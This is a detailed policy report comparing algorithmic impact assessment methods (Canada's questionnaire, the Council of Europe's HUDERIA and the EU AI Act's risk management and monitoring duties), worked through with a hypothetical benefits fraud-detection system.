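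For the benefits software, this avoids the earlier dispute about whether to rate likelihood per claim or per year. It also discards information, because an officer could leave every scored answer unchanged even if the supplier cut false flags from one claim in a hundred to one in ten thousand.

Most of the value judgments in this method are in the weights. Kaye interviewed two of the officials responsible and reported in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (2024) that the Secretariat sets each question's points by judging how significant the question is relative to the others. Every department therefore applies the same weights.

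Under this weighting, data questions can contribute more points than impact questions. A system with the highest score on every impact question and no points elsewhere would get 52 out of 169, or 31%, which is Level II, "moderate impact". Real systems score some points in other areas, but this one would need at least 35 more points to reach Level III. Under Australia's highest-rating rule, the same system would be high risk.

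Giving so much weight to factual questions about data probably makes the total more reproducible, because two officers can agree more easily on whether a system uses personal information than on whether its effect on people's dignity is "moderate" or "high". But it also makes the total a less valid measure of risk, since a system can do serious harm with little data.

### The mitigation threshold

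The total risk points form the raw impact score. A department deducts 15% from it if the mitigation score reaches 80% of the maximum, which currently means at least 62 of the 77 points. It then divides the result by 169 to find the level:

- Level I (little to no impact): 0–25%
- Level II (moderate impact): 26–50%
- Level III (high impact): 51–75%
- Level IV (very high impact): 76–100%

These ranges leave small gaps. For example, a score of 43 is 25.4%, which falls in neither Level I nor Level II in the published table.

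A system with a raw score of 90 shows how much the mitigation threshold can matter:

| Raw score | Mitigation score | Score after any deduction | Percentage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 61 | 90 | 53% | III |
| 90 | 62 | 76.5 | 45% | II |

The 62nd mitigation point takes 13.5 points off the risk score, and the first 61 have no effect. The level determines the extent of human involvement in decisions, among other requirements. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) also lists continuity strategies and contingency plans among the documents for Levels III and IV only.

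For most systems, however, the deduction doesn't change the level. It lowers the level only for raw scores of about 44 to 49, 87 to 99 and 129 to 149. A system with a raw score of 60 is at Level II with or without it. Most teams therefore have almost no incentive to reach the threshold, though a few have a strong one. A smoother rule, such as a small deduction for each mitigation point, would reward every improvement and make a single doubtful answer matter less.

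The Government of Canada invites departments to use its online form, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, as many times as they need, and the form displays their scores. This helps a team learn which features of its design create risk. It also lets a team with 61 mitigation points look for one more answer to change.

Many of those answers show whether a safeguard exists but earn no points for how well it works. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticised the mitigation questions for covering whether documented processes exist but not the design details that might cause harm. The 2025 wording adds boxes where officers summarise some of these processes, so a reader can at least judge them.

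At the design stage, many mitigation questions concern what the department plans to do, so a first assessment can credit safeguards that nobody has built. Australia's pilot had the same problem. The raw score also reflects some safeguards, not just inherent risk. Version 0.10.0 gave two mitigation points for assigning someone responsibility for the system, but the 2025 version puts that question in a risk area.

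### Unknown answers and repeat assessments

An officer who doesn't know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But for risk questions, it means an unknown answer gets the lowest risk score. A department that bought software without finding out who collected the training data could score lower than one that asked and learned it was a private company.

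The 2025 version softens this by adding an "unsure" option to a few questions, such as whether the training data contains biases that could lead to discrimination. Officers who choose it must explain why they are unsure. Extending the option to all the risk questions, and giving it nearly as many points as the worst answer, would give departments a reason to find out the correct answer.

The lowest-score rule matters most at the start of a project, when officers know least. Departments complete the questionnaire at the beginning of the design phase, and the result guides the safeguards and consultations that follow. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) gave 38 university students a short description of an imagined AI product and had teams complete one of three assessment forms, including Canada's. Many said they lacked the information to answer. In a real department,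 some of those gaps would lower the impact level under the rule.

A second assessment, just before the system goes into production, can correct this. It must reflect the system the team actually built, and the department publishes it as the final result. If it gives a higher level than the first, the team may discover extra requirements when changes are expensive.

After that, departments must review and update the assessment on a schedule, and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. The earlier rule required updates only after such changes. Adding scheduled reviews is an improvement because they should also detect a shift in the mix of claimants. The Secretariat sets no fixed interval, but it suggests more frequent reviews for systems at Levels III and IV, systems that affect many clients, and systems whose environment changes quickly.

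Repeat assessments are hard to compare because the questionnaire keeps changing. The first version, now kept as the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, had about 57 questions. Version 0.10.0 had around 80, and the current one has 106. A department that reassesses an unchanged system after several years could get a different impact level because the questions and weights have changed.

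### The employment insurance assessment

Employment insurance pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs. When new information about a claim arrives, officers recalculate the benefit, which creates about 300,000 pieces of work a year. To reduce the backlog, the department responsible trained a model to predict whether each recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme could then close the cases with no predicted change and prioritise the rest for officers.

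Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the points for every answer. The maximums at the time were lower than today's, as an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* shows:

| Area | Points scored | Maximum at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 2 | 27 |
| System | 0 | 0 |
| Algorithm | 0 | 6 |
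| Decision | 1 | 7 |
| Impact | 9 | 42 |
| Data | 18 | 44 |
| **Raw impact score** | **30** | **126** |

The raw score was 30 points, or 24% of the maximum, which put the system at Level I. Questions about data accounted for 18 of those points, including four each for using personal information, drawing on several sources and connecting to other IT systems. Effects on rights, dignity, health, income and the environment all received the lowest rating, "little to no impact", worth one point each. The mitigation score was 29 out of 46, or 63%, too low for a deduction from the raw score.

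The rating for income is open to question. To explain it, the department wrote that the model identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90%, and that in the worst case the model places a claimant who is owed more in the "no change" group. The 90% figure is ambiguous. If it means that one in ten "no change" predictions is wrong, closing 100,000 such cases would leave 10,000 errors, some of them affecting people who are owed money.

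As safeguards, the department planned for staff to check a random sample of the "no change" cases and for an officer to recalculate a claim if the claimant asked about it. But Level I does not require a department to notify people that it uses an automated system, so an underpaid claimant might have no reason to ask.

Other answers are also debatable. The officer answered that the clients were not particularly vulnerable, although they had lost their jobs. The same paragraph about reducing the backlog is given as the explanation for how long the effects would last, the effect on rights, and the effect on equality and dignity. That paragraph describes the system's benefits but doesn't mention what happens when the model is wrong. Two answers also contradict each other, with a "yes" both to connecting with other IT systems and to using information only within a closed system.

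Level II began at 33 points. If each step up an impact scale added one point, an assessor who chose "moderate" for rights, health and income would have reached it. The project would then have needed a peer review, in which an outside expert first checks the answers and confirms the level. Level I projects don't need this review, which is a weakness in the design because an error that lowers a score to Level I also removes the check most likely to find that error.

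Canada's immigration department published a higher result for one of its systems, with a raw score of 52 and a mitigation score of 35, which put it at Level II (IRCC, 2023). With the same maximum scores as in the employment insurance case, the system was two mitigation points short of the deduction. The deduction would have lowered its score from 41% to 35%, which is still Level II.

### Whether assessors would agree

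Two officers who enter the same answers in the same version of the questionnaire will get the same level, and anyone can inspect its open-source code. But officers may answer differently about the same system, because the 2025 version doesn't define "moderate", "high" or "very high" impact. They have even less guidance than Australia's vague descriptions provide.

As with the Australian tool, assessors can agree on the overall result while disagreeing on individual answers. Suppose that five answers need judgment, and that on each one, each of two assessors independently has a 20% chance of choosing one step higher, which adds one point. They would give the same five answers only about 15% of the time. They would agree on the level 89% of the time if the score without those extra points were three points below the next level, as in the employment insurance case, but only 56% of the time if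 it were one point below. A study of this method should therefore include systems with scores close to the boundaries between levels.

No published study appears to have had independent assessors re-score a Canadian system. Johnson and Heidari came closest, since their students used version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire, but they studied the students' opinions and concerns, not whether teams with the same product reached the same score. Their sample would also have been too small to measure agreement, with only about two teams for each combination of form and product. Disagreement seems likely, because some students who used the Canadian form didn't understand how their answers became points, and some found its questions vague. Johnson and Heidari recommended studies in which people think aloud as they answer, to test whether they interpret the key terms in the same way.

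The officials Kaye interviewed acknowledged that the quality of assessments varies. IT departments often completed the early ones, and the officials thought results improved when lawyers and experts in the relevant service took part. This suggests that the choice of assessors affects the answers, but it doesn't show by how much.

Two officers could give identical answers and both miss harms that the questions don't cover. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared the immigration department's assessment of its visa triage system with discussions among applicants on Reddit. For these applicants, waiting and uncertainty were serious harms in themselves, but the assessment did not adequately capture them. People who post on Reddit may not be typical applicants, so the study can't show how common these harms are.

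A re-scoring study would be feasible. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* holds published assessments, at least some of them in a machine-readable format as well as PDF. Researchers could remove the answers, have several teams answer the questionnaire from the project descriptions, and compare the results. They would also need the evidence behind the original answers, and departments may withhold some of it, as the immigration department does with certain rules in its system.

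The sample would be small because departments had published only 22 assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department. By comparison, *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) counted 409 systems in the federal government's AI register, although many are internal tools that may not need an assessment. Published peer reviews could provide further evidence if researchers counted how often a reviewer changed an answer or a level. But reviewers see the department's answers before forming their own view, so they would probably agree with the department more often than an independent assessor would.

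## The Council of Europe's method for harm to human rights

HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's guidance for judging how an AI system could harm human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. HUDERIA splits the judgment of a system's effect on people's rights into several smaller ones, whereas officers who fill in Canada's questionnaire choose one word for that effect, such as "moderate" or "high". Public bodies and companies can both use HUDERIA, but it has no legal force, even in countries that have joined the Council's treaty on AI.

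HUDERIA has four elements: an analysis of the system's context, engagement with the people it may affect, a detailed risk and impact assessment, and a plan to prevent or repair harm. Assessors consider the same four variables for each potential harm, first roughly in the context analysis and then in the detailed assessment.

### Scale, scope, reversibility and probability

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) defines the variables. For the benefits software with caseworker checks in place, they might look like this:

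| Variable | Meaning | A wrongly stopped benefit payment |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How serious the harm is | A claimant without savings can't pay the rent |
| Scope | How many people it affects, and for how long | 200 claimants a year, each without income for six weeks |
| Reversibility | How far people can return to their earlier situation | Back pay replaces the income but not a lost home |
| Probability | How likely the harm is | Almost certain over a year, but one in 10,000 for a single claim |

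Severity combines scale, scope and reversibility. Rating each one separately helps to explain disagreements. If one officer rates a stopped payment "major" and another "moderate" on a single severity scale, the ratings don't show why they differ. Three separate ratings might show that both officers consider the loss of income serious, but only one expects back pay to put it right.

Scope also includes exposure, the proportion of a group that suffers the harm. Without caseworker checks, the software wrongly stops 20,000 claims, or 1% of the total. If 5,000 of those stops affected a group of 50,000 claimants who move often, that group's rate would be 10%, which an assessor who looked only at the total would miss.

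The variables overlap, however. Assessors must consider whether vulnerable people would suffer more seriously (scale), in greater numbers (scope) and with less chance of recovery (reversibility). These are different effects, but an assessor who rates all three higher only because claimants are poor counts the same fact three times. HUDERIA also sets no fixed levels for the variables and no standard period for probability, so the earlier problem of whether to rate probability per claim or per year remains.

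### A few grave harms and many small ones

Suppose the agency adds an automated identity check that delays 1.5 million payments by one day each. The delays have a much larger scope than the 200 wrongful stops, but most claimants recover as soon as the money arrives, whereas the wrongful stops are serious and hard to reverse.

The delays add up to 1.5 million days without money, about 180 times the 8,400 days caused by the stopped payments. Most people would probably still consider the stopped payments worse, since a one-day delay rarely makes anyone lose their home. But a harm that is small on average can still be grave for some people. If one delay in a thousand led to a missed rent payment and lasting debt, 1,500 people would suffer serious harm, far more than the 200 whose payments stop. An assessor should therefore record those cases as a separate harm scenario.

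The Council of Europe says a method of combining the variables may account for both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many. For democracy and the rule of law, the method may instead emphasise wide and long-lasting effects. The guidance doesn't specify how much weight each should get.

### The Risk Index Number

The original design did give weights. The Council of Europe's first committee on AI commissioned it from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, which submitted a proposal in September 2021 and published it in 2022. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, proposed this formula for each potential harm:

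**Risk Index Number = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood**

Gravity is their term for scale. The points are:

| Gravity | People affected | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or minor: 1 | Up to 10,000: 0.5 | Unlikely: 1 |
| Serious: 2 | 10,001–100,000: 1 | Possible: 2 |
| Critical: 3 | 100,001–1,000,000: 1.5 | Likely: 3 |
| Catastrophic: 4 | Over 1,000,000: 2 | Very likely: 4 |

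A total of 5 or less is low risk, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high. Assessors base gravity on the worst case. Harm is serious if it temporarily degrades someone's dignity or integrity, and critical if the degradation is significant and lasting.

For the benefits software, an eviction would do lasting damage, so gravity is 3. If the 2 million claims come from more than a million people, the number affected adds 2. A wrongful stop is almost certain over a year, which adds 4. The total is 9, which is very high. But an assessor who considers a single claim would choose "unlikely" and get 6, which is moderate.

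The points for the number of people affected are based on everyone the system would affect at full scale, directly or indirectly, so every harm from one system gets the same points for it. The wrongful stops score 9 whether there are 20,000 a year or 200, because at least one a year is almost certain either way. The team reconsiders the number of people affected by each harm in the later impact assessment, but by then the index has already influenced how much scrutiny the system gets.

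Leslie and colleagues add the points instead of multiplying them because they regard the levels as roughly logarithmic, the approach Levine recommended for risk matrices. This fits the number of people, since each band starts at ten times the last. A tenfold increase in people adds half a point, so one extra point of gravity counts as much as a hundredfold increase. One step in likelihood also counts as much as a hundredfold increase in people, which is harder to defend. If "likely" means a better than even chance, moving to "very likely" can't double the probability. Leslie and colleagues chose to give gravity and likelihood double weight, but the total doesn't track the expected amount of harm.

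An error in the proposal shows how sensitive the risk bands are. The text gives a likely, serious harm affecting up to 10,000 people as an example of high risk, but the formula scores it as 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate.

The formula does not include reversibility, although the gravity levels partly reflect it by separating temporary from enduring harm. The later impact assessment has a separate four-level scale for reversibility. It omits probability or makes it secondary, because the proposal follows United Nations guidance that puts the severity of human rights harms first.

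The highest index number determines the recommended level of scrutiny, much as the highest rating does in Australia. The proposal handles missing information better than Canada's questionnaire, which gives an unknown answer the lowest score. Under the proposal, a team that answers "unsure" to a question about risk factors should find the answer before continuing the project.

### How the formula became optional

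The Council of Europe's next committee, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), kept the variables but dropped the formula. In an undated confidential draft, which the civil liberties group Statewatch has put online, the CAI Secretariat promised a "uniform approach" to identifying and evaluating risks but left the formula to each country. It reasoned that national authorities know their own circumstances best. At that point, the Secretariat planned to attach the method to the future treaty as an annex.

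The committee adopted the final methodology on 28 November 2024 as separate guidance. The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) states that it is neither mandatory nor an aid to interpreting the treaty. The final version added reversibility to the variables for the first, rough analysis. It also made combining the variables optional, and users may do so with a calculation, a risk matrix or a set of rules. The project team itself can make this choice, so even two agencies in the same country may use different methods.

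The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers approved supporting resources for the context-based risk analysis on 25 February 2026 (Council of Europe, *HUDERIA Model*, 2026). They contain 34 entries on risk factors, a list of 17 areas of concern, such as privacy and equality, and a guide to the sectors where each concern may arise. They don't restore the formula or supply levels for the variables. The Council of Europe states that they are neither examples of best practice nor minimum standards.

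The closest thing to a scale in the Council of Europe's method is a set of examples for the number of people affected. A chatbot at a local charity with 60 employees is "small", a system for 10,000 job applicants a year is "moderate", one for 1.2 million insurance customers is "large", and one for more than 50 million people is "very large". The method sets no boundaries between these categories, so an assessor has to guess whether a system for 200,000 people is moderate or large.

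### Risk factors and triage

The resources are more useful for finding harms than for rating them. They group risk factors, meaning conditions associated with a greater chance of harm, into three contexts:

- **Application:** the sector, the law, the number of people affected and any history of discrimination. One example is a tool that social workers use to decide who gets benefits.
- **Design and development:** the quality of the data, bias, security and testing. One entry warns that a single accuracy figure can hide errors that fall mainly on vulnerable groups.
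- **Deployment:** privacy, staff training, misuse and the system's influence on decisions. One entry describes "illusory" oversight, in which people nominally supervise a system but mostly follow it.

The last of these describes the caseworkers who approve flags in bulk. An officer who read it would have a reason to check how long caseworkers spend on each flag before counting their review as a safeguard. The Turing proposal also sorted risk factors into moderate, major and prohibitive. The lack of a legal basis, for example, was a prohibitive factor, which meant the team was supposed to stop. The approved resources don't have these classes, so an officer who finds six risk factors has no rule for what to do next.

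The context analysis ends with triage, in which assessors decide whether the system needs the rest of the process. They also consider "zero questions" about whether to build the system at all, including whether existing methods would solve the problem better, whether the data are good enough, and whether the organisation can afford the safeguards. The benefits agency might find that random checks by trained staff catch as much fraud with fewer wrongful stops.

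According to the Council of Europe, a team may find the later elements unnecessary if the potential impacts are "insignificant or unlikely". Read literally, the "or" lets a team end the assessment because a harm is unlikely, even if it would be fatal. This is hard to reconcile with the UN guidance, which gives priority to severity. An agency could correct this by requiring the full assessment for any irreversible harm to life, health or housing, unless it has good evidence that the probability is negligible.

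### Consulting people and repeating the assessment

Stakeholder engagement has five steps. The team identifies the groups affected, considers how its own background may limit its view, sets objectives, chooses a method of consultation and carries it out. The second step is useful in practice because officials with steady salaries may assume that a claimant can borrow money for six weeks. Claimants and housing charities could tell them how soon landlords start eviction proceedings, which directly affects how reversible the harm is.

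Consultation should make ratings more valid but could make them less reproducible, since two teams that speak to different claimants will hear about different harms. A shared record of what people said would let a second team rate the same evidence. The engagement step is optional, and the April 2026 edition lists the supporting resources for that step as still to come.

Teams using HUDERIA should plan reviews for each phase of the project until the system is retired. Reasons for a new review include changes to the data or design, harmful incidents, new laws, and shifts in people's behaviour that make the training data outdated. A recession that changed the mix of claimants would clearly count, whereas under Australia's tool it might not. But the Council of Europe leaves the triggers and thresholds to users and sets no interval between reviews, so a careless agency could go years without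 one.

The available remedies also change over time. The first choice is to avoid a harm, then to reduce it, then to restore people to their earlier situation and, failing that, to compensate them. Before launch, the benefits agency could avoid most of the harm by deciding to keep paying claimants while it investigates flags. Once payments have stopped, it has to find the people affected and repay them, and some will have been evicted before the money arrives.

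### The dispute over scoring rights

Some legal scholars object to any method that scores harm to rights. Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, trace this view to the way courts decide whether someone violated a right, since a court can find a violation without proof of measurable harm. If the benefits software flagged people because of their ethnicity, the agency would have discriminated against them even if every payment arrived on time. Scores also tend to give more weight to harms that are easy to measure, such as lost money or injury, than to losses of privacy or free expression. Scoring a violation also makes it tempting to offset it against savings or a good result for another right.

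Supporters of ranking reply that teams can't fix everything at once. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights tell companies to start with the most severe harms when they have to prioritise, and warn that delay can make some harms harder to repair. The other harms still need attention. Leslie and colleagues accept that no right ranks above another in general and that cost-benefit analysis can't settle human rights questions. They intended the index only as a provisional guide to how much scrutiny and consultation a project needs.

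Malgieri and Santos take a position between the two. They treat a violation as a yes-or-no matter but argue that interference with a right comes in degrees. Staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with their private life, filming them there interferes more, and filming them in their living room interferes even more. The EU's highest court also refers to measuring the seriousness of an interference when deciding whether a public interest justifies the interference.

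They nevertheless criticise existing scales, which often define severity with near-synonyms such as "gravity", "intensity" and "magnitude". This criticism partly applies to the Turing proposal, which defines critical harm as "critical prejudices or impairments" of rights. But the proposal also distinguishes between temporary and enduring harm, which is a difference assessors can check.

The objection is much stronger against using a score to approve a system than against using one to decide which harm to tackle first. HUDERIA's triage includes a comparison of benefits with risks and a separate judgment of whether the system is compatible with human rights, but the methodology doesn't say which comes first. An agency should judge compatibility first, because otherwise a large predicted saving could influence its view of whether discrimination is acceptable.

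Probability is ambiguous too. Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, two legal scholars whose work Malgieri and Santos discuss, focus on the uncertainty over whether a situation amounts to a violation. An assessor could be sure that the software will wrongly stop some payments but unsure whether a court would find that this violates a right. Two assessors who agree on the facts about the software could therefore give different ratings, if one rates the probability of wrongly stopped payments and the other rates the probability that stopping them violates a right.

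### Fundamental rights assessments under the EU AI Act

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require a fundamental rights impact assessment from certain deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use an AI system. This duty is separate from the risk management that the Act requires of developers of high-risk systems. It covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of high-risk AI for credit scoring or insurance pricing, according to Russo Botero and Scott (2025) in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*. A benefits agency in the EU would be covered if its software counted as high-risk. The duty starts on 2 December 2027, according to Rijo (2026) in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*.

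Deployers do the assessment themselves, using a template from the EU's AI Office, and send the completed form to a national authority. Russo Botero and Scott fear that this will encourage a "tick box culture". They want deployers to discuss the system with affected groups and independent experts, explain their decisions, and remain open to not using the system. They also argue against relying only on closed questions. Their approach would probably reveal more harms, but open answers are harder to compare, and a public body would have to pay for the extra work.

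The Act's wording adds to the uncertainty. Malgieri and Santos point out that the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but Article 27 refers more broadly to an "impact on fundamental rights". A deployer could reasonably wonder whether the assessment should include an impact without measurable harm. On Malgieri and Santos's account of rights, it should, and leaving it out would exclude much of what Article 27 is meant to protect.

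*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) gives advice to people who apply for or receive EU research funding. Its method avoids some of the problems with scoring. As Rijo describes it, assessors give each right one of four levels for likelihood and one of four for severity, without numerical scores or averages across rights. The advice is not official EU guidance, so deployers under Article 27 don't have to follow it.

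### Different formulas, different priorities

The freedom to choose a formula makes HUDERIA results hard to compare. Suppose that three agencies agree on every fact about the 200 wrongful stops and the 1.5 million one-day delays, but combine the variables differently:

| Rule | Wrongful stops | One-day delays | First priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Index Number | 3 + 2 + 4 = 9, very high | 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, high | Stops |
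| Total days without money | 8,400 | 1.5 million | Delays |
| Harms that money can't fully repair come first | Top priority | Lower priority | Stops |

HUDERIA permits all three rules, and the result can change even within one rule. If an agency counted only the people each harm affects, the stops would score 7.5 on the Risk Index Number and the delays 7, so both would be rated high. A national authority that received only the final ratings couldn't tell whether the agencies faced different risks or calculated their ratings differently.

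A compulsory formula would solve that problem but could spread a poor value judgment to every agency, as Canada's weights may do. Less drastically, agencies could publish their rating for each variable, the evidence and period behind it, and their combination rule, so that anyone could apply a single rule to all the assessments. This would work only if the agencies also shared definitions of the levels, which the approved resources don't provide. No published trial appears to have had two teams assess the same system with HUDERIA, so it is unclear how much their ratings would differ even before they applied a formula.

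## The EU AI Act and risk management throughout a system's lifecycle

The EU AI Act requires repeated risk assessment of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. This duty falls mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or sells it under its own name. For the benefits software, the supplier is the provider and the agency is the deployer. The Act requires separate judgments of whether a system is high-risk and, if it is, how large its risks are.

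### The Act's definition of risk

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The Act has no scale for probability or severity and no rule for combining them. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, show that "probability", "severity" and "combination" each have several reasonable readings, and that the same system can have different risk levels depending on which readings are used.

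A probability estimate depends partly on how the assessor treats harms that nobody has seen yet. Suppose the supplier tries its software on 500 claims and finds no wrongful stops. One assessor might estimate the probability as zero. A more cautious one would use the highest rate that the trial can't rule out with 95% confidence, which is about 0.6%, or 12,000 wrongful stops a year among 2 million claims. The first approach rewards a supplier for collecting little data. Gasiola and colleagues call choosing a convenient interpretation in this way "risk hacking", and recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations.

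The rule for combining probability and severity matters just as much. An assessor could multiply the two, screen risks by severity first and estimate probabilities only for the serious ones, or screen by probability first and assess severity only for the likely ones. An assessor might be comparing the 200 wrongful stops, the 1.5 million one-day delays, and a 4% chance that a faulty update stops 200,000 payments. Screening first for harms at least as serious as a week without income would remove the delays, while screening first for probabilities of at least 10% a year would remove the faulty update.

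Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a severity-first approach. For example, it bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, and the ban doesn't depend on the probability of harm. This reading is plausible for how the Act categorizes systems. But Article 9, which governs the risk assessment itself, doesn't specify an order, so a provider could still multiply likelihood by severity.

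### Article 9 step by step

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires a risk management system with these steps:

1. **Identify risks.** The provider lists the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. One is that the software flags valid claims from people who move often.
2. **Evaluate intended use and foreseeable misuse.** The provider estimates how large the risks are, including those from predictable misuse, such as caseworkers approving flags in bulk.
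3. **Add findings from monitoring.** After launch, the provider looks for further risks in the data it collects about real use.
4. **Choose measures.** The provider first removes or reduces risks through design, as far as this is technically feasible. It then adds safeguards for the risks it can't eliminate, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training.
5. **Judge the residual risk.** It must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole.
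6. **Test the system.** The provider tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it set in advance, and must do so before launch at the latest.

The order of measures in step 4 is useful because a rule built into the system is harder to bypass than an instruction in the manual to be careful. For example, the system can be designed so that a flag cannot stop a payment until a caseworker has entered a reason.

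Step 5 requires an acceptance limit for each hazard and another for all hazards combined. Suppose the software has five hazards, each of which wrongly stops 100 payments a year, and the supplier accepts up to 150 for each. Every hazard is within its limit, but together they stop 500 payments a year, and the supplier needs the combined limit to judge whether that is acceptable. Article 9 doesn't set either limit.

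The thresholds in step 6 also need a rule about uncertainty. Suppose the supplier's limit requires 95% confidence that the software wrongly flags no more than 1.5% of claims. If the software wrongly flags 100 of 10,000 test claims, the upper bound is about 1.2% and it passes. If it wrongly flags 10 of 1,000, the observed rate is still 1%, but the upper bound is about 1.7% and it fails. Without the confidence requirement, the software would pass both tests, and the supplier would have little reason to pay for the larger one.

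Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. The supplier can't stop the agency from dismissing half its caseworkers, but it can warn that the error rates it promised depend on how much time caseworkers have for each flag.

### What "continuous" requires at each stage

Article 9 describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process" that runs throughout the lifecycle, with regular review and updating, but it sets no interval for the reviews. An annex to ISO/IEC 23894, the voluntary international guidance on AI risk management, adds detail by matching risk management tasks to the lifecycle stages in ISO/IEC 22989. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which turns the Act's requirements into technical checks, also uses ISO/IEC 23894 for the analysis that Article 9 requires.

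For the benefits software, a stage-by-stage plan might look like this:

| Stage | Evidence available | Risks that may first appear | Event that reopens the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | Court cases and complaints about similar software | No legal basis, or a purpose that the software can't serve | The agency asks for flags to stop payments automatically |
| Design and development | Past claims and early error rates | Groups that the agency investigated most in the past look most fraudulent | The team adds a new source of data |
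| Verification and validation | Error rates on claims with known outcomes | High error rates for small groups | The software misses a threshold |
| Deployment | A trial with live claims and real caseworkers | Bulk approval of flags, faults in the link to the payment system | Caseworkers approve flags faster than they could read them |
| Operation and monitoring | Appeals, complaints and random audits | Harms that no test covered, new tricks by fraudsters | Successful appeals rise, or someone suffers serious harm |
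| Continuous validation | Repeated tests on recent claims | Errors that grow as claimants change | An error rate crosses its limit |
| Re-evaluation | A year or more of outcomes | A purpose or acceptance limit that no longer suits the agency | A new law, or a safer alternative |
| Retirement | A list of open flags and stored records | Claimants left with flags that nobody will resolve | Staff find another system that still uses the flags |

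Harm is easiest to avoid early, when evidence is scarce. At inception the agency can change its plans in a meeting. After a year it has good data, but partly because some claimants have already lost income. "Continuous" risk management therefore requires the agency to give a provisional rating at each stage, without waiting for better evidence, and to name an event that would change that rating.

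### Monitoring and changes after launch

*Article 72* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on how each system performs throughout its lifetime, following a written monitoring plan. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

The supplier of the benefits software will struggle to do this alone, since only the agency knows whose payments stopped and which appeals succeeded. Article 72 allows the provider to use data from deployers, and Article 26 requires deployers to monitor their systems and inform the provider where relevant. A sensible contract would specify which figures the agency sends and how often. Those figures should include results from audits of randomly chosen flags, because many people with a good case never appeal, so data on appeals alone would make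 the software look safer than it is.

The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. The first high-risk duties start three months after that deadline, so suppliers who wait for the template may have little time to build a monitoring system based on it.

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment under Article 43 if it undergoes a "substantial modification" after launch. This assessment is the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's high-risk requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

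Retraining the model every quarter is not a substantial modification if it follows a plan that the supplier documented at the start. Using the software to set the size of payments would be one, unless the supplier had planned for it, because it changes the software's purpose. A recession that brings in new claimants is not a substantial modification, because nobody has changed the software. If the supplier reassessed risk only after substantial modifications, it would therefore miss the recession's effects.

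The exception for planned changes creates an incentive to write vague plans. A plan to "retrain the model as needed" could cover almost anything, so a useful plan would set limits on the retrained model's data sources, features and error rates. Systems with many possible uses are harder to plan for. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, includes a case in which a general-purpose AI system moves into a high-risk field and gains agentic capabilities, meaning that it can carry out tasks with some independence.

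### A data-drift problem from first signal to new rating

Data drift occurs when the data a system receives starts to differ from the data its developers used to build and test it. Suppose the benefits software wrongly flags 0.5% of claims from people who had one employer in the past year and 5.5% of claims from people who had several. At launch, 10% of claims come from the second group, so the software wrongly flags 1% of all claims.

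Before launch, the supplier and the agency agree on limits. Up to 15 wrongful stops per 100,000 claims is acceptable, 16 to 50 requires new safeguards within a month, and more than 50 is unacceptable.

The first signal comes in March, after a recession, when a monthly check of incoming data shows that 30% of claims now come from people with several employers. A shift of that size is one of the agreed review triggers, so the supplier reopens the assessment, even though the shift doesn't prove that anyone has been harmed.

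In April, auditors investigate a random sample of flags. They find that the error rate within each group hasn't changed, so the average has risen to 2%. They also find caseworkers, who now have twice as many wrong flags to deal with, miss three in 100 of them instead of one.

| | At launch | April audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claims from people with several employers | 10% | 30% |
| Claims wrongly flagged | 1% | 2% |
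| Wrong flags a year | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Wrong flags that caseworkers miss | 1% | 3% |
| Wrongful stops a year | 200 | 1,200 |
| Wrongful stops per 100,000 claims | 10 | 60 |
| Rating | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

Wrongful stops have risen sixfold without any change to the model. A supplier that monitored only the model's error rate in each group would have seen no increase, and one that monitored the average error rate would have seen it double.

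The new rating also depends on having numerical limits. On Australia's pilot matrix, with the numbers of people assumed earlier for each severity level, 200 wrongful stops are "major" and 1,200 are "severe". Both are almost certain over a year, so both are high risk, and the reassessment would not have changed the rating. The Turing Institute's index would also have stayed at 9.

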